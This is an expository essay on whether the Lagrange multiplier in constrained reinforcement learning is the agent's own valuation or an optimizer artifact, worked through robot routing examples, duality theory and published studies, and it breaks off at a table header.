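# Whether a Lagrange multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning is a valuation the agent holds or an artifact of the optimizer

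## The multiplier and the question it raises

Constrained reinforcement learning trains software agents to do a task well while keeping some unwanted by-product, such as collisions or energy use, under a limit. Most of these methods use a number called a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much is deducted from the agent's score for each unit of the by-product. Economists read such numbers as prices, and a price ordinarily belongs to a buyer or seller who would make the exchange at that rate. With a trained agent, it is unclear who that buyer or seller is, or whether there is one.

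### A robot with a limit

For example, a robot might carry parcels across a warehouse. The shortest route cuts through a zone where people walk, and the manager limits the robot's time there. The agent is the software that steers the robot. At each moment it receives a description of the robot's situation (where the robot is, which parcels are waiting, who is nearby) and picks an action. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, which papers write as π. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters by trial and error.

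Reward is the number that the designer's program assigns after each action, such as one point for every parcel delivered. The policy's return, J_R(π), is the total reward it earns in a shift, averaged over all the ways the shift might go. Cost is counted separately in the same way, with one unit for every second in the walking zone and an expected total of J_C(π). The limit, d, is the largest expected cost that the manager permits, which in this example is 60 seconds a shift.

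Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built simulated tasks very close to this one. Their robots cross a cluttered floor where circles mark hazardous areas, and by default the simulator assigns a cost of 1, separate from any reward, for every step a robot spends inside a circle. They sum reward and cost over episodes of finite length, as one would over a shift. Theoretical papers more often let an episode run forever and discount later rewards and costs so that the sums stay finite.

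The formal name for the robot's problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. The problem is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Researchers usually credit the framework to Altman's work in the late 1990s. It has changed little since, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the same definition.

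The limit applies to an average, so a robot can comply with it by spending 20 seconds in the zone on most shifts and several minutes on a bad one. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, such as a cap on the probability of a high total or a separate limit for every situation the robot can be in. All averages within the limit are also equally acceptable, so 30 seconds is no better than 60. Ray and colleagues think this fits safety requirements, which generally have a level below which further reductions make nobody meaningfully safer.

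### From a limit to a weight

Designers can dock the robot a fixed number of points for each second in the zone, and often have, but the right number is hard to pick. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is the profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm changes the fine until the car meets it. Bista (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent facing a collision penalty of 100 points may still choose the collision if it expects to earn more elsewhere. According to Ray and colleagues, nobody has a formula that turns a safety requirement into the right penalty and that a designer could check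 before training starts.

So the designer states the limit, and the method finds the penalty. It does this by replacing the constrained problem with a single expression, the Lagrangian:

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The first term is the return. The bracket is expected cost minus the limit, so it is positive when a policy exceeds the limit, zero when the policy meets it exactly and negative when the policy stays below it. The multiplier λ, which is never negative, converts this difference into units of reward. If reward is measured in parcels and cost in seconds, λ is measured in parcels per second.

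Suppose the robot has three policies. The direct one delivers 100 parcels a shift and spends 200 seconds in the zone, the mixed one delivers 80 and spends 60 seconds there, and the detour delivers 70 and never enters. With a limit of 60 seconds, the Lagrangian is as follows.

| Policy | Parcels | Seconds in zone | λ = 0 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 | 200 | 100 | 79 | −40 |
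| Mixed | 80 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Detour | 70 | 0 | 70 | 79 | 130 |

If cost has no weight, the direct policy scores highest and the robot breaks the limit. A weight of 1 makes the detour score highest, and the warehouse loses ten parcels a shift that the limit would have allowed. The mixed policy, the best one within the limit, scores highest only if λ lies between 1/7 and 1/6 of a parcel per second. In papers, λ* denotes such a multiplier, the value at the constrained optimum.

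Expanding the bracket in the Lagrangian gives the term λd, which is the same for every policy, so once λ is fixed, the limit no longer affects which policy ranks first. The robot is in effect maximizing parcels minus 0.15 times seconds. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that choosing such a weight amounts to designing one combined reward. They also prove that, under mild conditions, varying the weights gives the same set of best trade-offs between the objectives as varying the limits. A designer who somehow knew λ* could drop the limit and aim for the same result using λ* as a fixed weight.

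The limit stays in the problem because λ can vary. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the full problem as a maximum over policies of a minimum over λ. If a policy exceeds the limit, the Lagrangian falls without bound as λ grows, so the policy cannot attain the maximum. If a policy is under the limit, the Lagrangian is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that comply, as in the original problem.

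In practice, people avoid choosing λ by hand when they can. Paternain and colleagues warn that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem, because no simple relation connects a weight to the cost of the resulting policy. The usual algorithm starts from some value, then raises it during training while the agent's cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under. The result approximates what economists call a shadow price, the gain in the best achievable result from loosening a limit by one unit. For example, if a production line already runs its maximum of 40 hours a week, the shadow price of an hour is the most the manager would pay to run the line for one more.

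### Four candidates for the owner

"Price" is a natural word in the production line example because the line has a manager who would pay to relax the constraint. The same mathematics yields a number for the robot, but papers attach that number to quite different things, often without mentioning the choice.

The multiplier may be a property of the problem. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) plots the best achievable return at each level of cost and describes the curve's slope as the marginal trade-off between the two. On this reading, λ* is fixed by where the warehouse shelves stand, where people walk and how the designer counts reward and cost. It would be the same if nobody trained a robot to work there.

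The multiplier λ may belong to the training procedure rather than to the agent. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats training as a control engineering problem. The limit is the setpoint, or target, the agent's measured cost is the reading, and λ is the control input that pushes the reading toward the setpoint. The paper accepts rules other than Lagrange's for setting λ if they make cost behave better during training. A thermostat opens a valve further on a cold day, but we don't treat the valve's position as a valuation held by the boiler. λ during training might likewise be only a control setting.

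The third candidate is the designer. Ray and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold out of their simulator and assign it to the system's human designer. Suppose the warehouse manager has seen the three policies above. She rejects the direct policy because she will not accept 140 more seconds for 20 more parcels, so she values a second at 1/7 of a parcel or more. She prefers the mixed policy to the detour, accepting 60 more seconds for ten more parcels, so she values a second at 1/6 of a parcel or less. These are exactly the bounds on λ*. But this inference holds only if she knew the options, and Spoor and colleagues observe that people often set cost limits arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive they are.

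Finally, the number may belong to the agent as a valuation, meaning a standing disposition that fixes how much of one thing the agent would give up for another. Some descriptions of the method suggest this. Bista calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation", though he does not say who has learned it. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) offers a more literal case. It trains three cooperating agents to search a database of linked facts for material that helps a language model answer a question. The system has budgets for edits, search steps and text, and the multipliers appear in the notation as "resource prices". The agent that makes edits scores each candidate, subtracts the price times the edit's cost, and makes the edit only if the result is positive and the budget has not run out. The price is therefore part of how this agent chooses, whereas the policy of an ordinary constrained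 agent maps the situation to an action without using λ, which was a quantity in the training program.

These answers are partly compatible. The same number can be the slope of a curve, the output of a controller and a fair record of what the manager would accept. The dispute is about whether the robot would also trade at that rate, or at any rate, and none of these descriptions implies that it would. The numerical value cannot settle this, since in the warehouse example the slope and the manager's implied exchange rate are the same number.

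### Why it matters whose price it is

People often set limits because they do not want to specify a trade-off. A manager who caps the robot's time among pedestrians may not be able to say how many parcels an injury is worth, and may think it a bad question. Similarly, one rule that Ray and colleagues use to compare trained agents ranks every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, whatever their returns, so no number of parcels makes up for exceeding the limit. But the Lagrangian methods they test train agents on an expression that trades parcels against time among pedestrians at rate λ, so enough parcels can offset any violation.

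If the agent leaves training with that rate as its own, the refusal has been lost. Suppose the value of a parcel doubles in the weeks before a holiday. A robot that always weighs a second at 0.15 then scores the direct policy at 179, the mixed one at 160 and the detour at 149. It takes the direct route and spends 200 seconds a shift among the pedestrians, more than three times what the manager permitted, even though its training and arithmetic were correct. If a parcel is instead worth half its usual value, the scores are 29, 40 and 44, and the robot stays out of the zone altogether. A robot that had adopted the limit itself would choose the mixed policy at all three parcel values.

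The contrast can be overstated. A limit of 60 seconds already allows some exposure, since a manager who would accept none would have written zero. Stooke and colleagues note that practical settings often allow some violation in exchange for performance, for instance where the limit includes a safety margin. Many cost limits are like this, and an agent that trades violations for reward may then be harmless or even what the designer wanted. The worry is about the other limits, where the designer meant to refuse that trade and would not recognise the multiplier as expressing her views.

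A definition of willingness to trade is enough to begin asking whether an agent has a price at all. An agent is willing to trade if it is disposed to accept more of one thing, such as time in the zone, for enough of another, such as deliveries. It doesn't need feelings or a stored number that an engineer could find in the network. Most philosophers would require more than this for valuing. An agent can also meet this definition while being willing to trade at a rate quite different from λ, in which case the multiplier would not be the agent's price.

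## What the multiplier measures at the optimum, and what it leaves open

At the constrained optimum, λ* is the shadow price of the limit, the rate at which the best achievable return increases as the limit is relaxed. This does not establish whether an agent at that optimum would give up return to relax the limit at that rate, or whether it acts as it does because of the rate.

### The best return at each limit

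Let P(d) be the highest return any policy can achieve with expected cost at most d. Plotting P(d) against d gives the return–cost frontier.

The frontier is easy to compute in a smaller example than the warehouse. A robot has three routes to its destination. The safe route has a cost of 0 and a return of 4, the middle route a cost of 2 and a return of 10, and the fast route a cost of 10 and a return of 18. The robot may randomize among them. Because the limit applies to the average cost, only the share of trips on each route matters.

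Under a limit of 1, the robot cannot take the middle route every time, but it can take it on half of its trips and the safe route on the rest, for an average cost of 1 and an average return of 7. No other mix within the limit has a higher average return. For example, taking the fast route on one trip in ten and the safe route otherwise also has an average cost of 1, but returns only 5.4.

| Limit d | Best policy | P(d) | λ* |
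|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always safe | 4 | 3 or more |
| 1 | Half safe, half middle | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | Always middle | 10 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Three quarters middle, one quarter fast | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | Always fast | 18 | 0 to 1 |
| 12 | Always fast | 18 | 0 |

When the limit is below 2, an extra unit of permitted cost lets the robot move half of its trips from the safe route to the middle one, which gains 3. Between 2 and 10, an extra unit lets it move an eighth of its trips from the middle route to the fast one, which gains 1. Above 10, the robot already takes the fast route every time, so raising the limit gains nothing and λ* is zero.

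The frontier has a corner where the limit is exactly 2. Tightening the limit by one unit loses 3, while loosening it by one unit gains only 1, so any λ from 1 to 3 is a valid multiplier. An economist would advise giving up at most 1 to loosen the limit by a unit and requiring at least 3 in return for tightening it by a unit.

### Why the multiplier is the slope

The envelope theorem implies that λ* is the slope of the frontier. When a quantity in the problem changes slightly, the theorem lets us find the change in the best achievable value by counting only the direct effect on the Lagrangian and ignoring the resulting shift in the best policy. The limit d appears in the Lagrangian only in the term λd, so raising d by a small amount δ adds λ*δ at the optimum, and P(d) rises by that amount.

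We can ignore the shift in policy even though the robot benefits from a looser limit only by changing its routes. Suppose the limit goes from 1 to 1.1. The robot now takes the middle route on 55% of its trips instead of 50%, which raises its return by 0.3 and its cost by 0.1. With λ at 3, the higher return adds 0.3 to the Lagrangian and the higher cost subtracts 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the change of policy has no net effect. The looser limit itself adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which equals the robot's gain in return.

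A slightly longer argument covers the corners as well. Take a λ* for which no policy has a Lagrangian above P(d), and let d′ be some other limit. The best policy under d′ has a cost of at most d′, so its return is no higher than J_R − λ*(J_C − d′), which subtracts something that is zero or negative. That quantity equals the policy's Lagrangian under the old limit plus λ*(d′ − d). Since the Lagrangian is at most P(d),

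P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

for every d′. A straight line with slope λ*, drawn through the frontier at d, therefore never passes below the frontier. Where the frontier is smooth, only the tangent has this property. At the corner above d = 2, every line with a slope between 1 and 3 has it.

This derivation compares two optimization problems with different limits and doesn't involve what an agent wants. A slope of 3 means that the best policy under a limit of 1.1 earns 0.3 more than the best policy under a limit of 1. This would still be true if two different robots followed the two policies and neither could have its limit changed.

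### Zero duality gap

The argument relies on a λ* that keeps every policy's Lagrangian at or below P(d). Not every optimization problem has such a multiplier, and without one, no single weight can replace the limit.

For any given λ, the highest Lagrangian that any policy reaches is at least P(d), because a policy within the limit has a bracket of zero or less and so scores at least its own return. The dual problem is to choose λ to make this maximum as low as possible. The duality gap is the amount by which the lowest maximum exceeds P(d). The scores for the three routes under a limit of 1 are as follows.

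| λ | Safe | Middle | Fast | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | −9 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | −18 | 8 |

A mix of routes scores the average of its parts, so it never beats the best single route. The lowest entry in the last column is 7, at λ = 3, which equals the best return under the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

If the robot could not flip a coin and had to take the same route on every trip, it could comply with a limit of 1 only by always taking the safe route, for a return of 4. The table would stay the same, so the dual problem would still give 7, leaving a duality gap of 3. The multiplier would also no longer be the slope of the robot's best return as the limit changes, because that return would stay at 4 until the limit reached 2 and then jump to 10.

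Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning problems in general resemble the robot with the coin. This is less obvious than the example suggests, because averaging two policies does not always average their results. For example, if one policy turns left at both of two junctions and another turns right at both, a robot that averages the two policies at each junction will sometimes turn left and then right, and end up where neither policy leads.

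Their proof avoids the problem by describing each policy by its occupation measure, the share of time (with later time discounted) that the agent spends in each combination of situation and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are averages too. In the junction example, an agent following this third policy tosses a coin at the first junction and then keeps to the chosen direction. If one limit allows a return of 4 and another a return of 10, the limit halfway between them must allow at least 7. This makes the frontier concave, meaning that equal increases in the limit never add more return as the limit rises, and a standard theorem then gives a gap of zero.

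The theorem requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which is that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. Slater's condition also bounds the multiplier. If a policy's cost is below the limit by a margin C, its Lagrangian at λ* is its return plus λ*C. This cannot exceed P(d), so λ* is at most the gap between P(d) and the policy's return, divided by C. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a bound of this form, with an added term for the step size of its algorithm. Under a limit of 1, the safe route has one unit of room and returns 3 less than the best policy, so λ* is at most 3.

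When the limit is 0, no policy can stay strictly below it, and every λ of 3 or more works equally well. With infinitely many policies, there may be no finite multiplier that works. For example, if the best return grew like the square root of the limit, the frontier would be infinitely steep at zero. The multiplier is therefore least like a definite shadow price when the limit is closest to a prohibition.

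A neural network can only approximate an arbitrary policy, which leaves a small gap. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is at most proportional to the approximation error, with a bound that grows with the multiplier and with how far ahead the agent looks. In their example, an agent on a grid can reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved the weighted problem exactly for each λ. It grew as they forced the agent to treat larger groups of neighbouring squares alike, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

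They also caution that the networks used in practice often output only the average action and perhaps its spread, and so cannot represent every policy. Like the robot without a coin, an agent restricted in this way may have a multiplier that describes trade-offs it cannot make.

Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) note in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* that random actions are often unacceptable where safety is critical, but that the best policy without them can be worse when the agent has finitely many situations and actions. They prove that the gap is still zero for deterministic policies if situations vary continuously and the agent has zero probability of landing in any exact situation. Natural variation in the agent's situation then replaces deliberate randomization. For example, a robot could take the middle route whenever it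 starts slightly to the left of some line, provided that it starts there on half of its trips.

### What the robot would give for an offer

Textbooks describe a shadow price as the most one would pay to loosen the limit by one unit. Read literally, this is a valuation, because it assumes someone who would trade return for a looser limit, up to some highest rate. If this description applies to the robot, then under a limit of 1 the robot would give up at most 3 units of return per unit of loosening.

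Course slides from the University of Waterloo show how such prices guide decisions. A manufacturer is thinking of making hammers, and a thousand of them would bring in $100. They would also use steel, molding capacity and assembly time that the company's current products need. The company multiplies the amount of each resource required by its shadow price and adds the results to get the opportunity cost, which is what it would lose by diverting these resources. The opportunity cost exceeds the revenue by $60, so the company should not make the hammers, and it can work this out without solving its whole planning problem again.

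The same test works on the robot. Suppose its cost limit is 1 and a customer offers it an extra job that would add one unit of cost and some return. The robot already uses its whole allowance, so to make room it can give up the middle route and take the safe route on every trip. This lowers its route cost from 1 to 0 and its return from 7 to 4, so it should accept the job only if the job adds more than 3 to its return. A job that adds 4, for example, would bring the total to 8. The threshold of 3 is λ*, as the argument for a valuation implies.

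Now suppose the robot has accepted a job worth 4 and a customer offers another with the same cost. The accepted job uses the full unit the limit allows, and the robot can't make room by changing routes because it already takes the safe route, which costs nothing, on every trip. Adding the new job would bring the total cost to 2, which exceeds the limit whether the job is worth 4 or 4,000. At most, the robot can replace the old job with the new one.

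An agent that always weighs cost against reward at a constant rate of 3 would behave differently from one that re-solves its problem in each setting and never plans to exceed the limit. Call the first a fixed-weight agent and the second a fixed-limit agent. Both accept the job worth 4. When another arrives, the fixed-weight agent subtracts 3 for the extra unit of cost, still comes out ahead, and accepts again. It would accept a hundred such jobs and run up a cost of at least 100 against a limit of 1.

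So the threshold of 3 is a rate of exchange among uses of the permitted cost. The robot gives up the middle route to do the job, and the total cost stays the same. Similarly, a traveller with a 20-kilogram baggage allowance might take out her boots to make room for books. Her choice shows how she ranks boots against books, but not that she would pay the airline for a heavier bag, much less that she would try to get one through check-in unnoticed.

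λ* is the rate at which an agent would give up reward for a higher limit d only if the agent can raise d and is disposed to give up reward to do so. The factory manager can meet both conditions, since she can pay for overtime out of her firm's profit. The robot can only choose routes and jobs, and none of them raises d. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) likewise describes constraints as restricting what policies can do. On that description, the limit determines which policies the robot may choose from. It doesn't show what the robot would give up for more options, just as a person's bank balance doesn't show what she would do for more money.

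Even for a manager, this interpretation holds only near the current limit. *Shadow Prices* warns that managers who build their own planning models are likely to misuse these figures and make expensive mistakes, especially capital investments they should not have made. It recommends ranging analysis, which calculates how far a quantity can change before its shadow price changes. A manager who saw a shadow price of 3 at a limit of 1 and paid 3 per unit to raise the limit to 10 would spend 27 and gain 11.

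A defender of the valuation reading could reasonably argue that the fixed-limit robot puts an infinite price on exceeding its limit, but that price is not the multiplier, since λ* was 3. The description also fails below the limit, where the robot puts no price on cost. Under a limit of 12, it takes the fast route every time and has two units to spare, so it accepts a job that costs one unit for any positive gain. The amount it requires for a unit of cost is thus zero while it has room, the value of whatever it must give up once the room is gone, and undefined when it has nothing left to give up. The offer worth 4, considered alone, would suggest that the robot has a price because it doesn't reveal this variation.

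### Ties at the optimal multiplier

The offers concern what the robot would do in new circumstances. One might still think that λ* explains what it does in the original circumstances, where there are three routes and a limit of 1. If the robot acts as it does because it weighs a unit of cost at 3, then that weight is arguably the robot's own, even if nobody ever makes it an offer.

But at λ = 3 the safe route, the middle route and every mix of the two have the same Lagrangian, 7. A robot that always takes the middle route incurs twice the permitted cost, and one that always takes the safe route gives up 3 units of return that the limit would have allowed. Both score the same as a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the routes. The middle route alone scores highest at λ = 2.99, and the safe route alone does at λ = 3.01, so no fixed λ makes the robot prefer the correct mix to both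 routes alone.

The limit, d, determines the proportions. For every d strictly between 0 and 2, λ* is 3, while the right share of trips on the middle route is d/2. An observer who knew only the multiplier could not work out whether the robot should take the middle route on 5% of its trips or on 95%. A multiplier of 3 explains why the robot avoids the fast route, which scores −9, but not why it takes the middle route half of the time instead of always. With safety limits, the proportion is usually what one most wants explained.

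This difficulty did not arise for the warehouse robot, because its limit of 60 seconds fell on a corner of the frontier, where the mixed policy scored highest for a range of weights. In general, when there are only a few policies to combine, many multipliers fit a limit at a corner, and all but the end values pick out the right policy. Only one multiplier fits a limit between corners, and it does not determine the policy.

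### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found a case in which the optimal multiplier does not narrow down the policy at all. An agent moves among three regions, R0, R1 and R2, and its action at each step determines where it will be at the next. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2. From either of those it can stay or return to R0. The designer requires it to monitor R1 and R2, spending at least a third of its time in each. Subject to that, it should spend as much time as possible at R0.

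In the solution, the agent chooses between its two available actions with equal probability at every step. In the long run it therefore spends a third of its time in each place, which meets both requirements exactly and leaves a third for R0, the most they allow.

The requirements in this problem are minimums, so each multiplier works as a bonus for time spent in a region, whereas the robot's multiplier worked as a fine. The agent earns 1 for each step at R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. If both bonuses are below 1, it does best by being at R0 as often as it can, which is half of the time because it cannot stay there. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, it does best by going to that bonus's region and never leaving. None of these policies solves the problem.

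The dual problem has its solution at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. At these values, each step earns a reward of 1 wherever the agent is, so every policy averages exactly 1. Subtracting 1/3 for each of the two requirements leaves 1/3. This equals the largest share of time the agent can spend at R0 while meeting both requirements, so the duality gap is zero. Slater's condition also holds, because an agent that stays in R1 or R2 with probability 3/4 at each step spends 40% of its time in each, more than the required third.

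λ* is correct as a slope here. If the designer requires one more percentage point of time in R1, the agent has to take it from R0. λ* is 1 because the three shares of time add up to a whole, which would be true whatever the agent was like.

λ* does not explain the agent's behaviour, because every policy is optimal for the weighted reward. That includes the policy that solves the problem, but also one that moves back and forth between R0 and R1 without ever visiting R2, and one that settles in R2 permanently. If the agent held the multipliers as valuations and had nothing else to go on, it would have no reason to prefer the policy that solves the problem to the other two.

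The gap can be zero even though the weighted problem is so uninformative, because a zero gap guarantees only that the constrained and weighted problems have the same best value, not the same best policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. A compliant policy's Lagrangian is at least its return, an optimal policy's return is P(d), and with no gap P(d) is also the highest Lagrangian available. But the converse can fail, as it does for the robot that always takes the middle route. To identify a solution among the maximizers, one has to know d and check that the policy meets this limit and, if λ* is above zero, uses it in full.

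Calvo-Fullana and colleagues think ties like these are widespread, not limited to problems built to produce them. Their argument rests on two familiar facts. With λ fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-reward problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Constrained problems, however, often have randomized solutions. When only a randomized policy solves the constrained problem, the proposition implies that this policy is among the maximizers at λ*, where it ties with at least one deterministic policy that does not solve the constrained problem.

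The amount of randomizing can be small. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves, for a broad class of problems, that with M constraints some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomizes. With a single limit, then, an agent may have to randomize in only one situation. But the outcome may depend entirely on that situation, as it does for the robot choosing a route. Of two policies that agree in all other situations, one can use twice as much of the limited quantity as the other.

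A single fixed value of λ is not enough, however accurate it is, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the multiplier keep changing while the agent acts.

### When the multiplier does determine the policy

All of this depends on several policies maximizing the Lagrangian at λ*. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say that if only one policy does, that policy is the solution, and their algorithm would still work but is unnecessary. Many engineering problems may well have a single maximizer, especially where the agent chooses from a continuous range rather than among a few distinct routes.

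For example, suppose the robot has only one route but can travel at any speed x from 0 to 4, with a cost of x and a return of 8x − x². Return rises with speed, but by less and less. Under a cost limit of 1, the best speed is 1, the best return is 7, and the slope of the frontier is 6. A robot that maximizes return minus 6 times cost is maximizing 2x − x², which has its single peak at x = 1. Randomizing between speeds would lower its score. The multiplier therefore fully determines the robot's behavior in this case, and a fixed penalty of 6 per unit of cost can replace the limit.

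Designers can also remove ties on purpose. Rozada and colleagues observe that recovering the best policy can be difficult even when λ* is known, so they add two terms to the Lagrangian. One penalizes large actions, and the other discourages large values of λ. Their algorithm converges to a solution of this adjusted problem, which is close to the original if the added terms are small.

A penalty of this type would help the robot with three routes. Let q be the share of trips on the middle route, with the safe route on the rest, and deduct 0.2q² from the score. The best share is then q = (6 − 2λ)/0.4. Under a limit of 1 the robot should have q = 0.5, which a multiplier of 2.9 gives with no ties. But the weight and the penalty produce this policy together, and the designer chose the size of the penalty. The policy is also very sensitive to the weight. At λ = 2.8, q = 1, so the robot takes the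 middle route on every trip and doubles its cost. If an agent absorbed a valuation from training with a 4% error, its behaviour could be as far from the limit as if the tie had never been broken.

The speed example is much less sensitive to errors in the multiplier. An error of 4% moves the best speed from 1 to somewhere between 0.88 and 1.12, and the cost moves by the same amount. The case for using the multiplier to explain what the agent does is strongest in problems like this one, because the weight is enough to produce the behaviour and small errors in it do little harm. But a fixed limit could also explain the behaviour. A fixed-price agent that charges itself 6 per unit of cost travels at speed 1, and so does a fixed-limit agent that may not exceed a cost of 1. Someone who watched them only under these conditions could not tell them apart.

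## How the multiplier changes with the limit, the environment and the units

λ* depends on the limit, on the building the robot works in, and on the units in which the designer counts reward and cost. People usually expect a valuation to be steadier than this. One could therefore argue that λ* is nobody's valuation, simply because it changes so easily. Whether that follows depends on what makes it change.

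### The limit

For the robot with three routes, λ* falls in steps from 3 to 1 to zero as the limit loosens, because the robot puts its allowance to the most profitable use first. Paternain and colleagues proved that frontiers are concave, so λ* can never rise as a limit loosens. For the robot that chooses a speed, λ* is 8 − 2d, which declines smoothly and reaches zero at a limit of 4.

In some environments, λ* hardly changes with the limit. For the warehouse robot, it is 1/6 of a parcel per second for any limit under 60 seconds and 1/7 for limits between 60 and 200 seconds. Raising the limit from 30 seconds to 150 would therefore lower λ* by only a seventh. The shelves and walkways happen to give a nearly straight frontier, so someone who worked only in this warehouse could easily mistake λ* for a constant.

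When the limit is above 200 seconds, λ* is zero even here, although each second among the pedestrians is as dangerous as before. λ* measures only how much the agent would gain from a looser limit.

### The environment

Suppose the pedestrian zone widens, raising the middle route's cost from 2 to 4. The other two routes, the rewards, the definition of cost and the limit stay the same.

| Limit d | λ* before | λ* after | Best return before | Best return after |
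|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.33 | 14 | 12.67 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Widening the zone halves λ* under a limit of 1, because an extra unit of permitted cost now lets the robot move only a quarter of its trips from the safe route to the middle one, instead of half. Under a limit of 3, widening the zone raises λ* by half. Before the zone widened, the robot could take the middle route on every trip without reaching the limit, so it used an extra unit to move trips from the middle route to the fast one, which gained 1. Afterwards, taking the middle route on every trip would exceed the limit, so the robot uses an extra unit to move trips from the safe route to the middle one, which gains 1.5.

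Widening the zone halved λ* under one limit and raised it by half under another. A change in what the allowance lets the robot do explains this more simply than a change in how much the robot minds exposing people to danger.

### Units and software

Stooke and colleagues point out that doubling every reward doubles λ* and leaves the best policy unchanged. They trained a simulated robot on one navigation task with the rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The multipliers ended up roughly tenfold apart, although the highest was still rising when training stopped.

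Changing the units changes the number for λ* but doesn't undermine the idea that λ* is a price. The warehouse robot's λ* lies between 1/7 and 1/6 of a parcel per second, which is the same as between 8.6 and 10 parcels per minute. But because the number depends on the units, most comparisons of λ* between tasks are not meaningful. Many simulated tasks award arbitrary points for reaching a goal, so a robot with a λ* of 3 in one such task does not necessarily weigh safety more heavily than a robot with a λ* of 0.15 in another.

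Depending on the software, the number in a training log may not be in units of reward per unit of cost. Some of the adjustments that software makes are harmless. For example, the code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a library of safe learning algorithms, subtracts λ times the cost signal from the reward signal and divides the result by λ + 1. If λ is 3, reward gets a weight of 1/4 and cost a weight of 3/4, so the ratio of cost weight to reward weight is still 3. The division only stops a large λ from causing very large changes to the policy.

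A second adjustment from Stooke and colleagues does change what λ means. Training improves a policy by following gradients. The reward gradient is the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises return fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. The cost gradient is the same for cost. Their method multiplies the cost gradient by β, the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient, so that the two weighted gradients are equally long when λ is 1. With this scaling, the weight on cost in units of reward is λβ, but the log shows only λ.

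At a compromise between reward and cost, the reward gradient and the weighted cost gradient cancel. The adjustment gives the two gradients equal length before λ is applied, so they can cancel only if λ is 1. Suppose the true slope of the frontier is 3 at the policy where training settles. The reward gradient is then three times as long as the cost gradient, so β is 3, but the logged multiplier is 1. If the slope were 1.5, β would be 1.5 and the logged multiplier would still be 1. Stooke and colleagues say that the adjustment encourages λ* = 1, and they count this as an advantage because engineers can use the same settings for many tasks. The adjustment also moves the shadow price from λ to β, so the logged multiplier no longer measures it.

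λ also depends on the rule that updates it. In plain dual ascent, a cost 50 units over the limit raises λ ten times as much as a cost 5 units over. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a system that updates λ with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. Adam's first step is the same size whether the agent is slightly or far over the limit. The λ values logged early in training therefore partly reflect the choice of optimizer.

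### Eight simulated tasks

The largest set of measurements comes from Spoor and colleagues, who expanded their study in March 2026 to eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robots. In four of the tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a simple robot must avoid certain areas or objects as it moves around a floor. In the other four, the robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward as fast as they can without breaking a speed limit too often.

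For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each from different random starting points. They plotted the resulting returns and costs to estimate the frontier, and picked the multiplier at which the smoothed cost curve crossed a given limit. They then trained policies with that multiplier and with two rules that adjust λ during training, at two limits per task. In total, they did 2,480 training runs.

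The estimated frontiers had three shapes. In one task, return rose steeply until cost reached about 20 and only slightly after that. In another, the slope was roughly constant. In a third, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again.

This last shape conflicts with the proof that frontiers are concave. Where a curve gets steeper, a robot could do better by tossing a coin at the start of each episode between a policy from the flat part and one from further up the steep part. Either training missed the best policies at intermediate costs or the smoothing distorted the curve. An estimated slope therefore depends partly on the learner. Spoor and colleagues tried a different learning algorithm on the Circle task in a preliminary test with five runs per setting, and got a different curve with a worse trade-off.

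The multipliers they selected also varied widely.

| Task | Tighter limit | Multiplier | Looser limit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
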